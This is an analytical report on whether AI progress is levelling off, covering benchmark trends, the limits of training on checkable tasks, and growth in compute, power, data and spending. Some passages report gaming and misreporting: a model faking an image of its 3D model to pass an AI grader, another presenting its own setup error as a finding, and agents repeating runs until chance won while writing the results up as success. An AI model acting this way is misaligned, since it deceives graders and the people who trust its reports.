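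The mathematics index shows how researchers can keep measuring progress after individual benchmarks saturate. It assumes that the probability of a model answering a question correctly is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Some models have taken both easy and hard tests, and their results put all the questions on a single scale. When the best models have solved the easy tests, the hard ones can still rank them.

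Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. On those lines, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

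A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the settings developers have recently trained for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in the speed of progress would have been hard to detect. Either way, WeirdML showed steady progress and no levelling off.

None of the eight curves was an S-curve, so the study did not directly test the Wharton hypothesis. It could still have found a slowdown if the later line had been flatter than the earlier one. The three measures that accelerated rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

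Epoch AI and the Wharton researchers agree that reasoning drove the recent gains. They disagree about what comes next because one projects a straight line and the other a logistic curve, which levels off. Progress since April has fit the straight line better. Mowshowitz reports that the doubling of pace METR found at Anthropic also appears on Epoch's index.

### METR's November update

METR's January tasks were too short to test the newest models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. The scores of the best models therefore depended on a few long tasks whose lengths were uncertain.

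The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November includes longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of frontier models is doubling about every 3.6 months.

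At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress this year has been near the top of the range she expected.

The new doubling time is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for the period since 2024. This difference does not show a slowdown, because the two figures come from different tasks, and changing the tasks can change the trend by at least this much. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of that change came from new scores for old models, since the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose.

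Some of the acceleration in 2024 may also be due to the uneven scale that Fithian found, on which a model's horizon can rise from 2 minutes to 30 with little real progress. Frontier models passed through most of that range between GPT-4o (May 2024, about 5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, about 60 minutes). But progress stayed fast on longer tasks, where the scale is more even. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon doubled every 3.3 months, or every 4.2 months excluding tasks with public descriptions.

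The human times remain the weakest part of the measurement, and Faisal reports that most of those in the new set are estimates. Errors in these times matter less for the trend, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves every model up or down together. METR also averages only the attempts in which a person succeeded, and ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%.

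METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. These people would have finished sooner than typical experts, making the tasks look shorter than they are. METR would then have underestimated the time horizons of recent models, and actual progress would be faster than its chart shows.

### What a real bend would look like

We can estimate how long it would take to notice a plateau in METR's data. Suppose the doubling time changes from *d*₁ to *d*₂, and that researchers compare one model from the moment of the change with a later one. If *σ* is the standard error of a single horizon, counted in doublings, the shortfall becomes statistically clear after about

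$$t=\frac{1.96\,\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{1/d_1-1/d_2}$$

If progress stops completely, 1/*d*₂ is zero. The table starts from a doubling time of 3.6 months and uses the precision of two of METR's past estimates.

| Precision of each estimate | Progress stops | Doubling time rises to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| As for GPT-5 (117 to 480 minutes) | 5 months | 11 months |
| As for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) | 9 months | 19 months |

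These figures are rough. Data from several models would shorten the wait, and because all models attempt the same tasks, some of the errors would cancel out, which would shorten it further. But a complete stop would probably be visible within a year, whereas a return to the older trend might take much longer to confirm. One disappointing release is weak evidence of either a stop or a return to the older trend.

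A slowdown is also harder to define than a stop. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that no measure of AI has even steps like a thermometer's. One more point on a benchmark may reflect a small improvement or a very large one, so a trend can bend on one scale and stay straight on another. In the Wharton analysis, the trend bent when the researchers measured errors in minutes but was straight on METR's logarithmic scale. But if the best models of 2028 can do nothing that those of 2027 could not, the line is flat on every scale.

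The most convincing evidence for a plateau would be successive models from several companies making no progress for a year or more on a fixed set of tasks, with many still unsolved. Some of the tasks should be of a new kind that developers have not yet trained for. Researchers would also have to check whether companies were withholding stronger models, since METR's November update covers only public ones.

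The forecast that AI will improve only on checkable tasks needs different evidence, namely that results on programming and mathematics keep rising while results on work that depends on judgment stay flat over several generations of models. METR has begun to collect data on work that depends on judgment, but according to Faisal it still has too few such tasks to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

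## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgment and real work

METR has too few judgment tasks to plot a trend, but other tests also provide evidence on whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to the rest of paid work. If those gains do not carry over, AI could plateau in most occupations while its scores in programming and mathematics keep rising.

### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks

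Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and training a frontier model takes an enormous number of attempts. A computer can cheaply grade a program by running its tests, or a formal proof by checking each step. Nobody can grade a research plan that way. Experts could read it, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. It may also take months to learn whether the plan was any good.

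A small calculation shows what unreliable grading costs. Suppose a grader marks each answer as good or bad and is right with probability *q*. On average, good answers then score only 2*q* − 1 points more than bad ones, instead of a full point. If about half the answers are good, the number of attempts needed to learn as much rises by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1}{(2q-1)^2}$$

A grader that is right 90% of the time raises the number of attempts needed by about half, and one that is right 60% of the time raises it 25-fold. The extra attempts help only if the grader's errors are random. If it consistently gives higher scores to confident prose, more training will make the model write more confidently.

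### How the gains might spread anyway

Pretraining text covers hard-to-check work such as law, teaching and management as well as code, so a better base model should have somewhat better judgment too. In 2025, METR analysed nine benchmarks in fields that included robotics, self-driving and computer use. It found that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing at rates generally similar to the seven-month doubling in software. But a benchmark needs a scoring rule, so these results are weak evidence about work that has none.

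Developers can also use one model to grade another. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tried this on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, and reported the results in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its researchers tuned an AI grader on four older models until it accepted about as much of their work as human evaluators did. When they gave it work from two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted only 6.3% and 8.3%.

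The AI grader could not use professional software well enough to inspect the work. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and a grader could notice this only by opening the 3D model itself. An AI model trained against the AI grader would probably learn to produce more fakes. The AI grader did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, which is encouraging because training depends mostly on telling better attempts from worse ones. But ranking AI models by their overall performance is easier than ranking two attempts at the same project.

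Long tasks are another way a model can learn judgment, because only the end result has to be checkable. *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, requires a long series of choices, but a computer only has to check whether the player won. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But a long attempt may yield only one grade, and while a game takes hours at most, a business strategy can take years to succeed or fail.

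### New results in mathematics

Models have made some of their largest gains in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. AI has also settled questions that nobody could answer before, which matters more for generality.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem of Knuth's, and an OpenAI model disproved a long-held belief about unit distances. OpenAI also reports that Astra helped solve longstanding mathematical problems, but it is unclear how much of the work people did.

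Such results require at least some new thinking, because there was no known answer to copy. But people had posed the questions and knew what would count as an answer. None of the results shows that a model can choose a question worth years of work, so they all fit the forecast that AI will keep improving only on checkable tasks.

Gains in mathematics weaken one argument for a plateau, that training on checkable tasks won't teach models judgment. Searching for a long proof requires constant decisions about which ideas to pursue and which to drop, and a proof checker can't grade those decisions individually. Models seem to have learned this kind of judgment from problems with checkable answers. It may not extend far beyond mathematics, however, since gains can differ even between two checkable fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that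 the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### METR's tests of judgment

The November update included the designs for new AI tests that METR's staff found useless, and it also reported how well models scored philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. That result also matters for training, because a model that judges arguments poorly would be a poor grader for another model learning to write them.

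There are no earlier results on these tasks, so they cannot yet show whether models are improving. A score of zero would also not reflect any progress that fell short of a useful design, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many human-made designs the same staff would accept. Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, told MIT Technology Review that the result did not surprise him, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

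METR had seen a similar pattern in earlier tests, so it is probably not limited to these two tasks. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary. That month METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

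OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar division of work at the company, where agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. They held the output to the standard for an employee, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

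The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

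Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the models' work on every task, so the score of 65% is not the share of tasks completed. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each independently with probability *p*, its chance of meeting all ten is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
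| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show how models could improve steadily for years at this sort of work and still seem to an employer to have plateaued, because they would hardly ever produce something the employer could use unchanged.

Epoch has repeated the trial in some form twice. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step and dropped it from the trial. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, and none met the standard for an employee. The tasks changed between February and October, so we cannot calculate a rate of improvement. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once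 models master them, the average will also understate progress.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is a larger test that researchers have repeated. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

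When the index came out, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Under eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 20%, so luck cannot explain the increase. A better setup might explain part of it. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. Employers could use the same setup, but because the setup changed, the increase is a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved.

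Not all the remaining failures reflect poor judgment, either. Success did not fall as projects got longer. Models could not transcribe music or playtest a fast video game, which skilled people do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Transcription depends more on accurate hearing than on judgment. Models are also getting better at ordinary computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, at about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes.

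OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven on the company's own research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, yet fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. Coding is among the easiest work to check, so something besides checkability must make those tasks hard. Naam's figures also imply that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. They fail many short tasks and complete many long ones, so reliability seems to be a bigger problem than task length.

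A high score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could replace a freelancer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the benchmark's projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already found the client, worked out what they want and written the brief.

Some experienced users think frontier models are already close to AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most of what many jobs involve. He still found important areas where the model fell well behind people, but wrote that its weaknesses had become harder to describe because simple errors and made-up facts were no longer the main problem.

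### Puzzles that test novelty

In Chollet's ARC-AGI-3, an agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal of each unfamiliar game by trying things. At the launch in March, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game while frontier models scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described a common failure in which a model correctly identified the immediate effect of an action but misread the game as a whole. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

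| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of the September jump came from the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% in a basic set-up, where it could keep only the notes it chose to write. It reached 99.9% when OpenAI's tools preserved its reasoning between moves. Both scores are far above the results from May.

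The test also measures how efficiently an agent learns, by counting its actions. About 500 members of the public played the games for ARC Prize, which set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models began solving the games. The result is strong evidence against the view that language models cannot learn unfamiliar rules from a little experience.

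However, success at one kind of novel puzzle has not always carried over to the next. GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 92.5% on the second, but under 8% on the third. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the same three tests. Sutskever's account of poor generalization would predict this pattern. Developers may also have practised on the games that ARC Prize made public, and it is unclear from the scores how much that helped. ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which means they are still checkable tasks.

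### Learning on the job

ARC-AGI-3 also tests a small part of the learning during use that Sutskever finds missing, since Astra learned the rules of each game while playing and kept them in its notes and its saved reasoning. The difference between its two scores suggests that better memory, without any new training method, can make up for some of what looks like an inability to learn.

A job is a much harder test, because it lasts for months, its goals change and nobody signals when a stage is complete. Taking notes might be enough for an agent to remember a client's preferences, but not to acquire a skill that takes a person a year of practice. To test this, researchers could give an agent a hundred assignments at one firm and compare its last ten with its first ten, then do the same with a new employee. They would have to use the same model throughout, because otherwise the agent could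 improve through the developer's updates without learning anything on the job.

### A ceiling, a lag or a fault of measurement

One reading of this evidence is that more training on checkable tasks will not raise judgment above a certain level. METR's results fit this reading, as does the fact that early gains on ARC-AGI did not carry over. The main evidence against it is the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work and scores have risen quickly.

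Progress on judgment and real work may instead lag a year or two behind progress on checkable tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the ratio of successes to failures rose about sevenfold in eight months. If it kept growing at that rate, models would match professionals on half the projects about seven months after Fable 5's result and on 90% after about 16 months, or around the end of 2027. This is probably too optimistic, since the improved set-up contributed to the increase and the remaining projects may be the hardest. At half that rate, models would still reach 90% within three years of Fable 5's result.

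Measurement may also explain part of the gap. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as extremely unrealistic, partly because a computer scores them all. If so, the scores overstate what AI can do at work. Tests of real work can understate it, by giving a model less context than an employee has or tools it cannot use well. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large such an effect can be.

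For self-contained paid projects, a lag fits the evidence best. For the judgment that goes into choosing a research direction, nobody has repeated a suitable test often enough to tell a lag from a ceiling. By the end of 2028, results like these should make the answer clearer:

| Test | Lasting ceiling | Lag | Fault of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing new AI evaluations, as in METR's task | Experts still reject nearly all of the models' designs but accept many by people | Experts accept designs by models about as often as designs by people | Experts who do not know the source reject most designs by people too |
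| Epoch AI's staff work, with the tasks held fixed | Average stays near two-thirds | Most tasks meet the standard for an employee | The same model passes once it has an employee's context and tools |
| Remote Labor Index, judged by people | Levels off well below half | Passes half and keeps rising | Rate depends more on the set-up than on the model |
| A new test of novelty | Each new test starts near zero, and scores rise only after developers train for it | New models do well on their first attempt | Scores depend mainly on how the software handles memory |
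| A hundred assignments at one firm | Last ten no better than the first ten | Improves about as fast as a new employee | Improves only when the agent can see the firm's records |

Some of these results could occur together. For example, developers might train models so heavily on freelance projects that the models pass half of the Remote Labor Index while still failing each new test of novelty. AI could then do a large share of existing computer work but would need new training for every new kind of job. That would be neither a plateau nor general AI, and how long it lasted would depend partly on whether developers could keep paying for the training.

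## Whether computing power, data and money can keep growing

Developers can keep training models for new kinds of jobs only if they have enough chips, electricity, data and money. AI progress so far has relied on fast growth in all four. A shortage could therefore start a plateau even if the training methods still worked.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

Current trends could continue until 2030, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind and based on 2025 figures. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest models of 2030 will need about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, and a cluster of chips that can train one will cost about $200 billion.

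Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips for long. Epoch AI expects the total computing power of the leading AI chips to grow only 2.3-fold a year. In 2025 a frontier training run used about 2.5% of that total, so developers could still give each new run a larger share. If training runs and the chip supply keep growing at these rates, a single run will need a quarter of the world's AI chips by about 2028 or 2029. Several companies train frontier models at once and also need chips to serve customers, so the share can hardly rise much further, and training compute could then grow only about as fast as the chip supply.

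The power that frontier AI needs is growing 2.1-fold a year. In mid-2025, the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Colossus, which needed about 300 megawatts. At that growth rate, the largest would need 12 gigawatts five years later. The world produces enough electricity, since AI data centres would use only 1 or 2% of it in 2030. Supplying so much power quickly in one place is harder, so companies will probably have to spread large training runs over several sites.

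Training datasets have been growing 2.7-fold a year, and developers might run out of good human-written text by 2030. They can also train on images and video, or on synthetic data generated by models. Reinforcement learning produces synthetic data mainly for tasks whose answers can be checked, so a shortage of human data would probably slow progress in judgment more than in mathematics or coding.

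Spending is also growing fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion this year, though not all of it is for AI. If their spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of current US GDP. Investors are unlikely to pay for that unless AI has already transformed the economy.

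The dates below are rough estimates based on these figures.

| Input | Recent or projected growth per year | When growth probably has to slow | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold | 2028–2029 | Each run would need too large a share of all AI chips |
| Computing power of all leading AI chips | 2.3-fold | About 2030 | New chip factories take four to five years |
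| Electricity for frontier AI | 2.1-fold | About 2030, sooner at single sites | Large power plants take years to build |
| Training data | 2.7-fold | By 2030 for human-written text | Good text is running out |
| Capital spending by the four companies | 1.8-fold | Before 2030 | Spending would reach trillions of dollars a year |

### Why larger projects take longer

In a separate analysis from mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow. It found that larger investments have longer lead times, meaning the time from planning a project to using the result.

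| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

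Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Investors are also unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They prefer to fund a smaller expansion, see how well the resulting models sell and then decide on the next.

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. A simple model gives a similar delay. In this model, OpenAI expands in 2.2-fold rounds and waits for each to pay off before starting the next. If a tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the length of a round, each round takes about four months longer than the one before. The rounds then take 12, 16, 20 months and so on, and OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars' worth about four years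 later than it would at the original rate.

So far, spending has not slowed. In January the four large companies planned to invest about $640 billion in 2026, and they have since added at least $80 billion. But there are signs of longer waits for capacity. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business has sold its capacity into 2028. The companies' forecasts imply that spending will be about the same in the fourth quarter as in the third, though they have spent more than they forecast before.

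Chip factories could become the tightest limit. A single developer would need new factories once its investment reached $300 billion, and the four companies together already invest far more than that. Their combined demand matters more than any one company's because they all depend on the same few factories. A factory that a chipmaker starts planning now would open in about 2031.

Companies can sometimes shorten lead times. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while a data centre of that size usually takes one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could help if they saw AI as urgent. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one.

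### Why reinforcement learning was cheap at first

Reinforcement learning gave developers a large improvement for very little extra compute, because it began as a tiny part of training. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, gives an example in which it adds just 1% to the compute for pretraining. Developers can then do ten times as much and raise the total by only 9%. Each further tenfold increase costs more:

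| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Total compute compared with pretraining | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | From 1.01 to 1.10 | 1.09-fold |
| From 10% to 100% | From 1.1 to 2 | 1.8-fold |
| From 1 to 10 times | From 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |
| From 10 to 100 times | From 11 to 101 | 9.2-fold |

In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that AI companies would soon be unable to increase reinforcement learning compute at little extra cost.

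He also argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included graphs of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The trend was similar in the training of o3, where a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

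Using other researchers' estimates, Ord calculates that a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times as much reinforcement learning. If that step started from Grok 4, the training alone would use about five years of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, after which most gains from reinforcement learning would have to come from longer reasoning, which makes every use cost more. Ord guesses that someone who now pays about $1 a day might go up to $10, but few people could pay $1,000.

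One reader of an online version, *How well does RL scale*, objected that more reinforcement learning raises the best result a model can reach, however long it reasons. The reader argued that GPT-4 could not match GPT-5 simply by thinking for longer. The reader also expected the next thousandfold increase to help at least as much as the last, and customers to pay much more for models that can do longer tasks. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, but said that somebody still has to pay for it. He thought businesses might pay 100 times as much for some work, such as coding, but doubted that this would be common.

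Another reader found a gap in Ord's explanation. Ord attributes the poor scaling partly to how little a model learns from each unit of compute in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model's score *P* rises with the logarithm of compute *C*, and that reinforcement learning needs *k* times as much compute for the same result. Then

$$P=a+b\log\frac{C}{k}=(a-b\log k)+b\log C$$

The factor *k* lowers the whole line without changing its slope *b*, so the explanation works only if reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as training goes on. This weakens the explanation, but the slopes on OpenAI's graphs are still shallow.

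The larger weakness is that Ord had only a few graphs, nearly all from one company. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study the question systematically. They fitted S-curves to their results, which makes it possible to predict how a large training run will perform from a smaller one. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* calls this the first definitive paper on the subject. The S-curves partly support Ord, because they show gains from any one training recipe eventually levelling off. But a better recipe can have a higher ceiling, and Ord's projection assumes the recipe stays much the same.

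Time horizons have since grown faster than Ord's argument suggested. The companies don't say how much of this growth came from more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better algorithms. Ord did allow for one or two more jumps, so he could still be right about what follows them.

### Why slower compute growth is not a plateau

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to grow a hundredfold is

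$$t=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

Up to GPT-4, each new GPT model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before it. An increase of that size takes 3.3 years when compute grows fourfold a year, and would take 13.7 years if growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year.

Better algorithms would shorten the wait, because they let developers do more with the same chips. The table shows how long compute and algorithms together would take to provide the equivalent of a hundredfold increase. The last row uses the estimate that Hobbs and colleagues cite for 2012 to 2023.

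| Compute needed for the same performance | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Does not fall | 3.3 years | 13.7 years |
| Halves every two years | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |
| Halves every eight months | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |

If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, then even with the large drop in compute growth, AI would progress as fast as it would with fourfold compute growth and no better algorithms. That would be slower than today's progress, but far from a plateau. The middle row is probably more realistic, since researchers need compute to test ideas and would find fewer good algorithms without it.

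### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could offset slower compute growth by helping researchers find better algorithms. The best evidence that it already helps is METR's study of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the study's main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

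According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The figure of 1.9 may be too high. Anthropic's models may have become better at the particular benchmarks than at other work, and the company had previously improved unusually slowly. Its staff also disagreed about how much AI helped. In informal polls, some put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these answers little weight because the respondents had not thought about them for long.

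Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document estimated a factor just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

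Experiments on individual workers have become harder to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025. It began a new study that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI look less useful than it was. Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. In a METR survey reported in May, 349 technical workers typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

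METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two models, so the benefit over working without AI could be larger. But the task was checkable, with a single number to improve.

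Models do much worse when they have to carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The models had not seen the paper describing that method, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, while Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look like a success. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still could not match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

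In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model and separate money for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents spent less than half of their $3,000 and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They asked for dozens of AI reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions.

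That study is small, and the judges knew an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change society slowly, co-wrote the study. But even the agents' own reviews were negative, so bias is unlikely to explain the result.

These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people still choose the ideas and AI does much of the engineering. But they suggest that the speed-up has a limit. If a fifth of the work depends on human judgment and AI cannot shorten that part, research can never become more than five times as fast.

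A much smaller speed-up might be enough to prevent a slowdown. When compute growth drops from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, progress loses a factor of about 2.9 a year. Algorithms have historically contributed a factor of about 2.8 a year, so AI would have to make them improve twice as fast to make up for this. AI may already be speeding up algorithmic progress that much at Anthropic. But Anthropic had plenty of compute for experiments, and nobody knows how much of the speed-up would remain if that compute stopped growing quickly.

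### How a fall in investment could start a plateau

Epoch AI lists a change in investors' mood as one of the most credible reasons AI growth could slow before 2030. Companies build data centres years before earning anything from them, and they increasingly depend on outside money. Meta is selling $35 billion of stock, according to Second Order by TKN, and Anthropic recently sold shares to the public for the first time. OpenAI could be ready to do the same in 2027, according to EconoTimes.

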